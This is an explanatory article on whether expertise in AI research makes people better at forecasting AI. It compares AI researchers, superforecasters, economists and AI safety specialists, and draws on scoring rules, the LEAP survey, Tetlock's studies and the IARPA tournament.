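# Does expertise in AI research make people better at forecasting AI?

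## What does it mean for one group to forecast AI better than another?

A forecast about artificial intelligence is a statement, usually with a date or probability, about what AI systems will be able to do, how widely people will use them, or what effects that use will have. Forecasters come from several professions and give policymakers who consult them very different answers. Enough time has passed to judge some of these forecasts, so researchers can begin to check whether people who know AI well are good at predicting it.

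Forecasts of when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive differ widely. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute put the question to its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regular survey of AI forecasts. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a median answer of 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who are generalists with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. Some AI safety specialists expect comparable systems within a year or two. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) gave a 35–65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks would arrive before 2028.

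The LEAP survey defined AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional (by 2025 standards) on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every primarily non-physical occupation. Running it must cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour. The survey's dates also assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert and the median superforecaster each considered 80% likely. Someone who held exactly the median expert's views would therefore put the chance of AGI at 20% by 2039 and 40% (0.8 × 0.5) by 2050. Different definitions probably do not explain the gap between the panel and the safety specialists, since beating top experts requires more ability than beating a 90th-percentile professional, though LEAP's definition also requires commercial availability and limits the cost.

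*AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026) recounts how the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed in the 1980s that eminent analysts of the Cold War fundamentally disagreed about how it was going. They disagreed so much that it was unclear what the word "expert" meant.

### The four groups

AI researchers study AI systems at universities or build them at companies, so they can claim to know how the systems work and which obstacles are real. Studies usually call them domain experts, but the label often includes other people. LEAP's "experts" include economists and policy staff as well as computer scientists and industry employees, so its median expert forecast is not the median forecast of AI researchers alone.

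Superforecasters earn the title by their scores. Most of those on the LEAP panel finished in the top 2% for accuracy in one year of a forecasting tournament that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, ran in the early 2010s; the rest did very well on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). Some people will come top of any large tournament by luck, but if luck were the main reason, most top performers would fall back toward the average the following year. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* (Mellers and colleagues, 2015) found that they stayed highly accurate for two more years, across hundreds of questions. Among all the tournament's forecasters, the correlation between one year's performance and the next was 0.65, according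 to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. On average, a forecaster who finished one standard deviation above the mean in one year would finish about two-thirds of a standard deviation above it in the next. This is good evidence of a lasting skill, but the questions were geopolitical, so it doesn't establish whether the skill carries over to AI.

Economists have a narrower claim to expertise in forecasting AI. They study how technologies spread through firms and how they affect output, wages and employment. This knowledge is quite relevant to a question about hours worked with AI, but less so to one about a mathematics test.

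AI safety specialists study the risks of advanced AI or work to reduce them, and some write forecasts for that purpose. Few other people have spent as long studying when very capable AI will arrive. This group overlaps with the other groups, since many safety specialists are AI researchers and some work at the companies whose products they worry about.

None of the four is obviously more credible than the others. In *Shrinking AGI timelines*, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours looked for someone who could tell a layperson when to expect AGI and found only "different groups of experts with different weaknesses".

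### Knowledge, judgement and access

"Expertise" can mean knowledge of the subject, skill at turning knowledge into probabilities, or access to unpublished information. A person may have any one of these without the others.

An engineer may understand in detail how companies train language models, but her training gives her no practice at estimating the chance that a model will pass some test by next December. To do that, she has to weigh the reasons for and against, consider how often similar predictions have failed, and settle on a number such as 30% or 70%. Specialists differ enormously in how well they do this. An article in the magazine Resources describes a check on experts who state ranges that they are 90% sure contain the true value of some quantity. Some experts' ranges contain it about 90% of the time, while others' do so less than 10% of the time. Both groups may know their subject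 equally well, but a reader who takes the second group's stated confidence at face value will be badly misled.

Forecasting skill can also improve without much new knowledge. The IARPA tournament's winning team, the Good Judgment Project, trained some of its forecasters in probabilistic reasoning, put some into teams, and grouped the best performers together. In INSEAD Knowledge's *The Secret Ingredients of ‘Superforecasting’*, Ville Satopää describes a statistical model he and his colleagues used to find out why these methods worked. The model divides forecasting error into bias (leaning consistently in one direction), noise (random scatter, as when a forecaster reacts to irrelevant news) and lack of information. Roughly half of the improvement came from less noise and a quarter from less bias, so about three-quarters came from handling evidence better. The remaining quarter came from more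 information. But these figures cover only those methods, applied to political questions, so they don't show how much a specialist's knowledge would add in a technical field.

Unpublished information is mostly limited to people inside frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models. They may know how a new model performs months before the public does. But this evidence can be hard to interpret. In the autumn of 2026 METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, examined internal evidence on how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, one of these labs. Much of the material that Anthropic withheld from publication had more than one plausible interpretation, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and researchers at both organisations remained significantly uncertain about it. METR estimated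 that progress at the company was running at about twice its historical rate, but Lifland and colleagues report that anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not have surprised METR's staff. Anthropic had also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders could not retrace how METR reached its published conclusions.

AI researchers might beat superforecasters on a set of questions because they understand the technology better, or because a few of them had seen unreleased results. They could also lose despite knowing far more about AI than the superforecasters.

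### How a forecast earns a score

A forecast can be scored only after resolution, when the question is settled under rules fixed in advance. Without such rules, two people who disagreed can each claim afterwards that they were right. "AI will transform medicine by 2030" is too vague to resolve this way. A question about the highest score any AI model will have reached on a named benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) by a given date is much better.

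The usual measure for a yes-or-no question is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower scores are better. Suppose one forecaster gives an event a 20% chance, another gives it 60%, and it happens. The first scores (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 and the second scores (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16. If the event had not happened, they would have scored 0.04 and 0.36.

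Forecasters get their best expected Brier score by reporting the probability they believe. If someone believes the probability is *p* but states *q*, their expected score is *p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)². The first term doesn't depend on *q*. The second is a penalty for misstating one's belief, and it is zero only when *q* equals *p*. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule, and Murphy and colleagues tie prizes for LEAP's panelists to such rules to get honest answers.

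The log score, also a proper scoring rule, is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Higher is better, and zero is perfect. With natural logarithms, the forecasters who said 20% and 60% score −1.61 and −0.51. When an event that forecasters thought nearly impossible happens, the log score can separate them much more than the Brier score does. If one forecaster had said 1% and another 0.1%, their Brier scores would be almost the same, 0.980 and 0.998, but their log scores would be −4.6 and −6.9. AI has a history of surprises, so the choice of score could determine which group does better.

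A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as their probabilities imply. For example, about 30% of the events they give a 30% chance should occur. Checking this requires many resolved questions. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports an analysis of about a million resolved questions from four forecasting platforms. The analysis found that collective forecasts generally matched how often events occurred but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

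A forecaster can be well calibrated while knowing very little. Imagine ten questions, three of which will resolve "yes". A forecaster who says 30% every time is perfectly calibrated and has an average Brier score of 0.21. Another can tell that five of the events will not happen, gives those 0%, and gives the other five 60%. This forecaster is also perfectly calibrated, because three of those other five events happen, but has an average score of 0.12. The second forecaster scores better because they are better at telling which events are more likely to happen, and one would hope that knowledge of AI helps with this.

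### Members and medians

The claim that one group beat another may mean that its typical member was more accurate or that its aggregate forecast was. An aggregate forecast combines many forecasts into one, often by taking the median. Its accuracy can differ a great deal from that of the group's typical member.

The forecasters who said 20% and 60% about an event that happened scored 0.64 and 0.16, an average of 0.40. The average of their forecasts, 40%, scores better, at 0.36. The Brier score of an averaged forecast always equals the average of the individual scores minus the variance of the forecasts, here 0.40 − 0.04. Averaging helps because guesses that are too high and too low partly cancel. The formula does not hold exactly for medians, but the reasoning is similar and the benefit can be large. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which brought together 169 domain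 experts and superforecasters, taking the median improved on individual accuracy by roughly one standard deviation, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

A group gains more from combining its members' forecasts when they make different mistakes than when they all make the same mistake. For example, if every AI researcher forecasts 20%, the median is 20% no matter how many researchers there are.

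Which group forecasts better can depend on whether one compares individuals or teams, and on who is in the team. In the summer of 2026, a contest on the forecasting platform Metaculus matched ten professional forecasters against 274 AI forecasting programs. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the professionals took the top four individual places and six of the top ten. But the gap between the professionals as a team and a team of the ten best programs was 0.26 points per question, far too small to distinguish from chance. A team of all 274 programs was 12 points behind the professionals.

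Medians also don't show how much the members of a group disagree. In LEAP's first three surveys, Murphy and colleagues attributed 51% of the variation in experts' forecasts to disagreement between experts and 49% to each expert's own uncertainty. A quarter of the experts thought that drugs discovered with AI would bring in most of the revenue from newly approved US drugs in 2040, and another quarter expected less than 10%. The three-year gap between the experts' and superforecasters' median dates for AGI looks very small compared with that spread.

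### When beliefs differ but nobody has a score

The AGI dates show what each group believes, but it will be a long time before we know which group is right. Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, superforecasters raised their estimate of AI's impact by 2040 about twice as much as experts did. This narrowed the gap between the groups, but it is weak evidence of who is right, because both could still be wrong.

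In the XPT, superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by 2030 that AGI exists, and domain experts gave a 9% chance. If he has not, the Brier scores will be 0.0001 for the superforecasters and 0.0081 for the experts, and the superforecasters will win by a trivial margin. If he has, the scores will be 0.98 and 0.83, and the experts will win by a margin about 19 times as large. Over many questions with the same pair of forecasts, the superforecasters would have the better average score if fewer than 5% of the events happened, and the experts would if more did. A single outcome, either way, is very weak evidence about which group has better judgement.

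It is also hard to extrapolate from how the groups do on easy questions. When their forecasts agree, the outcome can't show which group is better. LEAP participants forecast the longest software task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, that an AI model would complete with 80% success by the end of 2026. The median expert said 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5, so those two medians will score almost identically whatever happens. Accuracy on short-run questions may also be of little help in judging long-run forecasts. Once 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had resolved, the Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy on them and their views of the long-term risks to humanity.

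The answer to the AGI question also depends on the panel, because the question asks when more than half of LEAP's panelists will agree that AGI exists. Someone who expects AGI in 2035 but thinks the panel will be slow to admit it should give a later date. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, the pseudonymous writer titotal objected to an earlier LEAP question of this type, arguing that it mixed beliefs about AI with beliefs about the panel and that respondents had probably misread it. LEAP's team changed how its report described the question but maintained that the main findings stood. A vote gives a question about AGI a definite resolution, but it measures something slightly different from what most readers want to know.

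## When does knowing a field make people good at predicting it?

It will be years before anyone can score most long-run forecasts about AI, but psychologists have been scoring experts in other fields since at least the 1950s. They have found that some professionals make very accurate judgements in seconds, while others with just as much training do worse than a simple formula. Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a consensus, formed since the 1990s, that people can become expert at making decisions only under certain conditions.

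### Regularity and feedback

The best-known account of these conditions came from Gary Klein and Daniel Kahneman, two psychologists who expected to disagree. Klein had studied fire commanders, who can often settle on a good plan without comparing alternatives. Kahneman had once assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army, and he felt sure of his assessments even though feedback from the training school showed they had almost no value.

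Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, concluded that people develop reliable intuition only if their environment offers valid cues and they have had enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn them. Valid cues are observable signs that have a stable relationship with what happens later. Nurses in a neonatal unit can sometimes tell that an infant has a dangerous infection before the blood test comes back positive, because the infection produces early signs and the nurses have seen many sick infants. Stock traders get feedback every day, but practice does little to help them predict the price of a particular stock, because other traders would already have acted on almost any public information that could predict it.

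An environment can be regular without being certain. Good poker players lose many hands that they played well, but they win more in the long run, so people can learn the game. In other environments, people learn the wrong lesson from experience. Kahneman and Klein repeat a story about an early 20th-century doctor who had hunches about which patients would develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues and didn't wash his hands in between, so he infected them himself, which must have made his forecasts look very accurate.

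In *Competence in experts*, Shanteau (1992) suggested that researchers disagreed about experts because they had studied different kinds. Decision researchers had mostly studied people who judge human behaviour, such as clinical psychologists, while cognitive scientists had mostly studied people in fields with stable subject matter, such as physics. Shanteau found evidence of skill among astronomers, livestock judges, chess masters and insurance analysts, and poor performance among stockbrokers, psychiatrists, court judges and intelligence analysts. Experts tended to do well when the task was repetitive, the outcome was fairly predictable, feedback was available and they could break the problem into parts.

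Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both of Shanteau's lists. An auditor may be good at judging accounts receivable and much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Kahneman and Klein think most professions are like this. If they are right, asking whether someone is good at forecasting a whole field is a mistake.

Weather forecasters are good at predicting temperature and rain but less good at predicting hail. The same people make both forecasts, so general knowledge of the atmosphere can't explain the difference. But they forecast rain every day and know by the next day whether they were right, whereas they get far less practice with hail. Long-range political analysts lack such prompt feedback. Stock traders have it and still predict poorly, so it can't be sufficient. The weather must also contain regularities that forecasters can learn.

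### Knowing more and predicting no better

Camerer and Johnson (1991), in *The process-performance paradox in expert judgment*, asked how experts can know so much but predict so badly. They reviewed tasks such as choosing students for admission, assessing patients and predicting which offenders would reoffend. A regression equation, which adds up a few variables with fixed weights, was often more accurate than the experts. Training improved accuracy in some fields, but professional experience after training did not. Hambrick's (1998) summary of the chapter gives the example of full-time radiologists, who were no better than advanced medical students at detecting lung lesions.

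Camerer and Johnson attribute much of experts' poor prediction to rules in which the importance of one fact depends on another. For instance, an admissions officer might favour applicants who have both good grades and good test scores, instead of adding the two up. Such rules are easy to apply and make good stories, but they are also very flexible. Six variables can form 15 pairs, so an expert can usually find some combination that explains a case after the fact, but it may not hold for the next one. Someone who knows less has fewer combinations to choose from, which may be a small advantage.

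Experts are also inconsistent. Kahneman and Klein describe a 1970 study by Lewis Goldberg in which 29 clinicians used the personality tests of 861 patients to judge whether each was psychotic or neurotic. Goldberg built a statistical model of each clinician's judgements and tried it on new cases. The models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. They contained no knowledge that the clinicians lacked, but they weighted the test results the same way every time.

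In a review of 136 studies, mostly from medicine and clinical psychology, formulas predicted better than people in 63, people predicted better in 8, and there was no difference in the other 65. Kahneman and Klein do not take this as evidence that experts are inept. In most of the tasks, the available cues were only weakly related to the outcome. People have trouble detecting such cues and using them consistently, and the formulas were often wrong too. A formula needs a large set of similar past cases, and there are no past cases of AGI arriving.

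### Tetlock's political experts

After noticing how deeply analysts of the Cold War disagreed, Philip Tetlock spent about 20 years collecting experts' forecasts. He published the results in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*. He collected more than 82,000 predictions from 284 experts in politics, academia, business and journalism, according to WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game*. A typical question had three possible outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election. The experts divided ten points among the three according to how likely they thought each was (Collins, *Expert Political judgment*). Some accounts give a total of only about 28,000 forecasts, probably because they count each set of three as one.

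The experts answered questions both inside and outside their own fields, so Tetlock could compare specialists with well-read outsiders. Specialists had little or no advantage on average. Kahneman and Klein describe them as no better than untrained newspaper readers at long-term political forecasting. But Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, concludes from the book that experts are bad and others are worse. Both could be right, since an expert on Russia who answers a question about Brazil is a much stronger forecaster than a member of the public.

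Simple rules did better than most of the experts. According to *Foxes vs Hedgehogs*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, even the best human forecasters only approached the accuracy of a rule that extended the recent trend in each case. Formal statistical models were more accurate than all of the human forecasters.

Good forecasters differed from bad ones most in their style of thinking. Borrowing terms from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, Tetlock contrasted "hedgehogs," who know one big thing and apply it everywhere, with "foxes," who know many things and are less sure of themselves. The best foxes' predictions explained 20% of the variation in outcomes, while the worst hedgehogs' predictions explained less than 7%. Hedgehogs as a group did considerably worse than random guessing.

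The effect of expertise also varied with thinking style. Foxes forecast better inside their own fields than outside them. Hedgehogs were notably weak at long-term forecasts in their own specialty, and CXO Advisory, an investment research site, suggests that the more they knew, the less flexible they became. If that is right, the average difference between specialists and outsiders may be small because expertise helps some experts and hurts others. This seems relevant to AI, where some prominent people have one big idea about how the technology will develop. But a confident public manner is only a rough guide to how someone thinks, and Tetlock's result is a correlation, so it doesn't show that a hedgehog would improve by imitating a fox.

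The study has other limits. Tetlock's experts worked alone, which is far from ideal for forecasting, according to Cato Unbound. The questions were about politics and economics, and Kahneman and Klein think the task was impossible because large historical developments are too complex for anyone to forecast far ahead. That may be true of the long run, but some forecasters in the later IARPA tournament were consistently better than others on shorter-run political questions, so at least some political events are predictable. Poor forecasts over decades therefore don't show that specialists would also forecast the next year poorly.

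Some evidence suggests that shorter-range forecasts have the same problem. *Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts* compared 106 expert and 169 novice forecasts of what the parties to eight real conflicts would decide. The experts did little better than the novices, neither group did much better than guessing, and experts with more experience were no more accurate than those with less.

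### Scientists predicting results in their own fields

World politics may be too hard a test of expertise. DellaVigna and Pope (2017), in *Predicting Experimental Results*, gave academics a more favourable one. They paid nearly 10,000 online workers to press two keys alternately for ten minutes and offered different groups different incentives, such as a bonus per hundred points or a comparison with other workers. The experiment had 18 versions, each with about 550 workers. DellaVigna and Pope told 208 economists and psychologists the results of three versions and asked them to predict the other 15.

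As a group, the academics did well. The correlation between their average forecast and the actual results was 0.77, and the average was more accurate than 96% of the individual academics. But full professors were, if anything, slightly less accurate than assistant professors. Academics with more citations did no better, and neither did those who had worked on the incentive in question. The academics had wrongly expected highly cited people to be more accurate and PhD students to be less accurate.

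The academics beat non-experts on one measure but not another. They estimated how many points workers would score more accurately than undergraduates, MBA students and online workers did. DellaVigna and Pope also compared how well people ranked the incentives. Individual non-experts did just as well as academics at this, and the online workers' average forecast had a rank correlation of 0.95 with the results, against 0.83 for the academics' average. Non-experts had a good idea of which incentives would work better but misjudged the overall level of effort. A company choosing between incentives would mostly need the ranking, so it could have used either group's forecasts.

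This was an artificial task, and the academics spent only a few minutes on their forecasts. DellaVigna and Pope accept that experts might have an advantage where institutional detail matters more, as in health insurance. *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (2022) reused data from this experiment and others, and reached the conclusion in its title. For one set of experiments, the simplest model predicted that none of the nudges would have any effect.

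In a larger test, reported in *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change*, the Forecasting Collaborative (2023) gave 86 teams of social scientists 39 months of US data on measures such as life satisfaction, political polarisation and support for each party. The teams forecast up to 12 of these measures monthly for a year, starting in May 2020. The study compared their forecasts with those of 802 members of the public and three simple methods: the historical average, a straight line through past data, and a random walk, which starts from the latest value and adds changes like those seen in the past.

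The scientists beat all three simple methods on only one of the 12 measures. They were significantly more accurate than the public on four, though the evidence was strong for only one, life satisfaction. In a second round, which began six months later and involved 120 teams, they beat all three methods on five measures.

The pandemic made this an unusually hard year to forecast, but the simple methods were tested on the same year. About half of the teams chose to rely on theory or intuition without modelling the data, and these teams were less accurate. Teams with members who had published on the topic were more accurate, which is some evidence that expertise helps, but having such members explained less than 1% of the variation in accuracy. The scientists' confidence did not predict their accuracy.

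### Which questions about AI meet the conditions?

Someone forecasting the best score that any AI model will have on a benchmark a year from now has valid cues, because past scores usually form a trend. Feedback is fairly quick and hard to dispute, because companies release new models every few months and the scores are public. There are also many benchmarks, so the forecaster can practise on similar questions. These conditions are favourable, but much less so than in weather forecasting. A keen forecaster of AI might see a few dozen questions resolve in a year, while a weather forecaster sees hundreds.

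Benchmarks are also less stable than the weather. Companies may train their models to do well on a particular test, so a score can rise faster than general ability. No score can exceed 100%, so every trend has to flatten eventually, and researchers tend to replace a test once models have mostly solved it. A forecaster may therefore have only a couple of years to learn how any one benchmark behaves.

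A regular trend helps outsiders too, since anyone can extend a line on a graph. Specialist knowledge should be most useful when the trend is about to change. For example, someone who has read through a test might know that 5% of the official answers are wrong, and so expect scores to stall near 95%. If no such change is coming, an AI researcher may have no advantage over a careful outsider.

The arrival of AGI meets almost none of the conditions. It has never happened, so nobody has had practice at predicting it or knows which signs come shortly before it. People also disagree about what would count as AGI. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, went through Shanteau's list and found only one clearly favourable feature: people expect such predictions to contain errors. They suggested that forecasters could improve matters by breaking the problem into parts and making interim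 predictions they could check.

Forecasters can test their predictions about AI and learn from the results much more easily now than in 2012. For instance, they can predict the length of the longest software task an AI model will be able to complete by the end of next year, then check whether they were right. But they can't learn this way how far progress on such tasks leads towards AGI, because nobody has observed the final step to AGI.

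A good enough theory could make up for the lack of practice. Astronomers can date an eclipse centuries ahead because they have well-tested laws of motion. Forecasters of AGI have trends in computing power and performance but no comparable theory of what those trends will produce. Armstrong and Sotala similarly distinguish "grind" from "insight". People can estimate fairly well how long a large amount of known work will take, but they are much worse at predicting when someone will have a new idea. Armstrong and Sotala's example is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which nobody could sensibly date. Experts have something to extrapolate if AGI needs only more computing power and engineering, but their dates should be much less certain if it also needs new ideas. AI researchers disagree about whether it does.

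Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions of when human-level AI would arrive were indistinguishable from non-experts', based on 95 predictions going back to the 1950s. This result is wrong because they misread a spreadsheet column, as Grace (2016) explains in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*. The column recorded how each prediction had been justified, and several people appeared as both experts and non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that this was a mistake. When Armstrong sorted the predictions again, 54% of those from people working specifically on AGI put human-level AI 10 to 25 years away, compared with 27% of those from other AI researchers. The groups seem to have had different views, but there were few predictions in each, and the comparison doesn't show who was more accurate.

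An AI catastrophe is even harder to forecast. Smaller accidents provide some evidence about how AI systems fail, but extrapolating from them to a disaster that kills millions of people is as untested as extrapolating to AGI. Forecasters couldn't learn from a catastrophe that killed everyone, and they could be misled when no catastrophe happens. If safety specialists warn of a disaster, companies take precautions and nothing happens, the specialists may have been wrong or their warning may have worked, and the outcome alone won't show which. A successful warning would therefore look false, whereas the typhoid doctor's actions made his forecasts come true.

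This means that AI researchers' experience gives little reason to trust the dates and probabilities they state for AGI or catastrophe, though their forecasts could still be right. Superforecasters' records also give little reason to trust their forecasts on these subjects, because they earned those records on short-run questions with plenty of feedback.

### Does doing research train prediction?

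One might object that AI researchers get a lot of feedback in their ordinary work. Someone who changes a model's training data expects an improvement, and she may find out within hours or days whether she was right. Companies also use small training runs to estimate how a much larger and more expensive model will perform. After five years of this work, a researcher has tested thousands of expectations, so her position looks more like a weather forecaster's than a political analyst's. Behavioural economists run far fewer experiments, so DellaVigna and Pope's finding that seniority doesn't help may not apply to her. The academics in their study also predicted the size of effects better than non-experts did, so research training seems to have helped.

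The reason for doubt is that researchers can expect a result without recording a forecast. A researcher who knows the system well can usually find out why a change failed, and she learns more about the model by doing so. But unless she wrote down a probability beforehand, she may never notice if, say, 70% of the changes she felt sure of made no difference. The flexible explanations that Camerer and Johnson described would make this easy to miss. Researchers mostly get credit for explaining results in their papers, and few papers report what the researchers had expected.

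The questions also differ in scope. Whether a change will improve her own model is a narrow technical question, while the best score that any company will report next December also depends on budgets, release dates and competitors. Larrick and Feiler report that skill in one domain seldom transfers to another and can be fragile even within a domain. Chess masters remember positions from real games much better than weaker players do, but they lose this advantage when the pieces are placed at random. AI researchers could similarly lose their advantage when the field adopts new methods, because the patterns they know come from the old ones.

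Hands-on research probably improves forecasts of near-term technical results close to the researcher's own work. There is much less reason to expect it to help with forecasting the date of AGI or how quickly hospitals will adopt a product. The evidence is indirect, since it comes mostly from other sciences. A laboratory could test the first claim with little effort by asking its researchers to write down a probability for the result before each experiment, then checking whether those with more experience forecast more accurately.

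It would also show which individuals to ask. DellaVigna and Pope couldn't identify good forecasters by their rank or citations, but they could by their accuracy on a few of the questions. They used such results to help pick out a fifth of the undergraduates and PhD students, and this group was 15% more accurate than the academic experts on other questions.

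## Have generalist forecasters beaten specialists outside AI?

The best-known claim about superforecasters, who are chosen for their forecasting record, is that they beat US intelligence analysts with access to secrets by 30% using only public information. People often cite this as proof that good generalists predict better than specialists, but the comparison behind it never tested superforecasters on their own, and part of the gap probably came from how the researchers combined each side's forecasts.

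### The 30% claim

According to *Comparing superforecasting and the intelligence community*, David Ignatius reported the figure in a November 2013 Washington Post column after hearing it from someone in the IARPA tournament. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, who wrote the paper, both work for Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the Good Judgment Project. The usual source for the claim is an unpublished 2015 paper by Seth Goldstein, a programme manager at IARPA, and his colleagues, who compared forecasts on 139 questions that ran from autumn 2013 to early summer 2014. Fewer than a fifth of those questions had closed when Ignatius wrote, so he had probably seen other data, perhaps from the year before.

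The analysts' forecasts came from a prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. If a contract that pays $1 trades at 60 cents, the price implies a chance of about 60%. This market opened in 2010 on the intelligence agencies' classified network and used points instead of money. *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) reports that the market collected about 190,000 forecasts from 4,300 people before its funding ended in 2020.

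On the other side, the Good Judgment Project asked its forecasters for probabilities directly. It combined recent forecasts from selected participants using a formula that weighted them by each person's past accuracy, expertise and psychological test results. The formula then moved the combined forecast closer to 0% or 100%, a step known as extremizing. This can help because people often have different evidence for the same conclusion. Suppose two forecasters start at 50%, and each moves to 70% after seeing an independent piece of evidence. Their average is 70%, but someone who had seen both pieces should be at about 84%, because multiplying odds of 7 to 3 by 7 to 3 gives 49 to 9.

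Goldstein and colleagues found that the formula had a Brier score of 0.15, compared with 0.23 for the analysts' market, so the formula's error was about 35% lower. They picked this formula from about 20 methods after seeing the results, which would normally exaggerate its advantage, but several of the project's other methods scored within 2% of it.

The formula drew on thousands of ordinary forecasters and only a few dozen superforecasters. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (Leech and Yagudin, 2022) at first repeated the usual description of the result as a win for superforecasters. When a reader, Tim Oliver, objected in the comments, Yagudin defended the wording because Good Judgment Project researchers had described the result that way in a 2017 article. But on 14 March 2022, Yagudin reported that Good Judgment had confirmed Oliver's point that the study had no pool made up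 only of superforecasters. The review now credits the project's "best-performing aggregation method", and Yagudin wrote that he and Leech knew of no research comparing superforecasters with the analysts' market.

The two sides also combined their forecasts differently. The Good Judgment Project ran its own prediction market, with forecasters from much the same pool, and it did about as well as the analysts' market. In IFP's *Can Policymakers Trust Forecasters?* (2023), Leech and Yagudin estimated that the amateurs' advantage in a fair comparison was 10%, which was not statistically significant. A simple average of the project's forecasts did notably worse than the analysts. So the project's forecasters lost to the analysts, roughly tied with them or beat them by a third, depending on the method used to combine their forecasts.

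Leech and Yagudin suspect that the same formula would have improved the analysts' forecasts dramatically, but nobody has published a test of this. The gap might also exist because the project paid its forecasters, though only with $150 in gift cards for a year's work, or because the analysts may have given secret information too much weight.

Superforecasters alone might well have matched the formula. They had their own prediction market the following year, and Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler report no statistically significant difference in accuracy between that market and the formula on the same questions. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2024) similarly found that elite forecasters keep their advantage whether they trade in a market or state probabilities directly. Superforecasters would probably have beaten the analysts' market, but nobody knows by how much.

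Even a clear win for the generalists would be weak evidence about specialist knowledge. Intelligence analysts tend to specialise, but the tournament's questions covered a wide range of subjects, and analysts chose which ones to answer. Some of the market's forecasts may therefore have come from analysts working outside their field, such as an expert on the Horn of Africa forecasting the price of the rouble. Christian Ruhl, who co-wrote a white paper on geopolitical forecasting, raised this problem in the discussion under Leech and Yagudin's review.

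It is also unclear whether the market was more accurate than analysts' ordinary reports. Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, had five experienced analysts turn the wording of 99 forecasts from 41 intelligence reports into probabilities, and found that the market was more accurate. If so, the market was harder to beat than the reports that policymakers read. But Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate*, objected that the analysts' readings of the reports closely tracked their own opinions. The accuracy of the two had a correlation of 0.98, so the study may have measured the analysts' own accuracy more than that of the reports.

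Secret information can still be useful, and generalists who have only public information can be months behind. US intelligence described the risk of a Russian invasion of Ukraine as "notable" from early December 2021 and later as "very high". Forecasters on Metaculus did not put the probability above 50% until mid-February, according to IFP. People remember this case partly because the agencies were right, so we can't use it to estimate how often secret information helps.

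### Head-to-head tests in health

Leech and Yagudin were 99% confident that skilled forecasters beat the public and 95% confident that they beat simple statistical models. They were much less sure that skilled forecasters beat experts, because they found surprisingly few studies comparing the two. In most of these studies, the experts had aims other than accuracy or were too few to produce a good combined forecast. Only one analysis, which was unpublished, compared a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts.

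It used a contest described by Sell, Warmbrod and colleagues (2021) in *Using prediction polling to harness collective intelligence for disease forecasting*. Between January 2019 and March 2020, 562 volunteers answered questions about 19 diseases, such as how many US states would have high levels of flu-like illness. The average volunteer answered ten of the 61 questions. About 69% of the volunteers worked in public health or had another health-related background. The contest also included 132 skilled forecasters whom the company Hypermind had vetted in its prediction markets, and only 11 of them had a health background.

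According to IFP, the experienced forecasters were only 3% more accurate than the experts in the unpublished analysis, and experts with forecasting experience did best. The experts had all volunteered for a forecasting contest, so they may have been better at forecasting than most health professionals.

The final leaderboard fits this pattern. Seven of the top ten had a health background and five were Hypermind forecasters, so two were both, including the winner. Those two came from a group of 11 people. The other 121 Hypermind forecasters took three places, and the roughly 375 remaining health professionals took five. Ten people are too few to prove much, and the scoring also rewarded those who forecast early and often, but one would expect a result like this if knowledge of disease and forecasting skill each helped.

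The contest also shows that a formula for combining forecasts can greatly improve accuracy without any change in the forecasters. On 54 of the questions, the average volunteer had a Brier score of 0.466, no better than giving every possible answer the same chance. (Most questions had several possible answers, so these scores aren't comparable with the yes-or-no scores above.) A simple average of everyone's forecasts scored 0.331. A formula that favoured recent forecasts and people with good records, then extremized the result, scored 0.245 and beat every individual. Its error was 26% lower than the simple average's, which makes the 35% gap between the Good Judgment Project and the analysts much weaker evidence of a difference in talent.

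### Forecasting a pandemic

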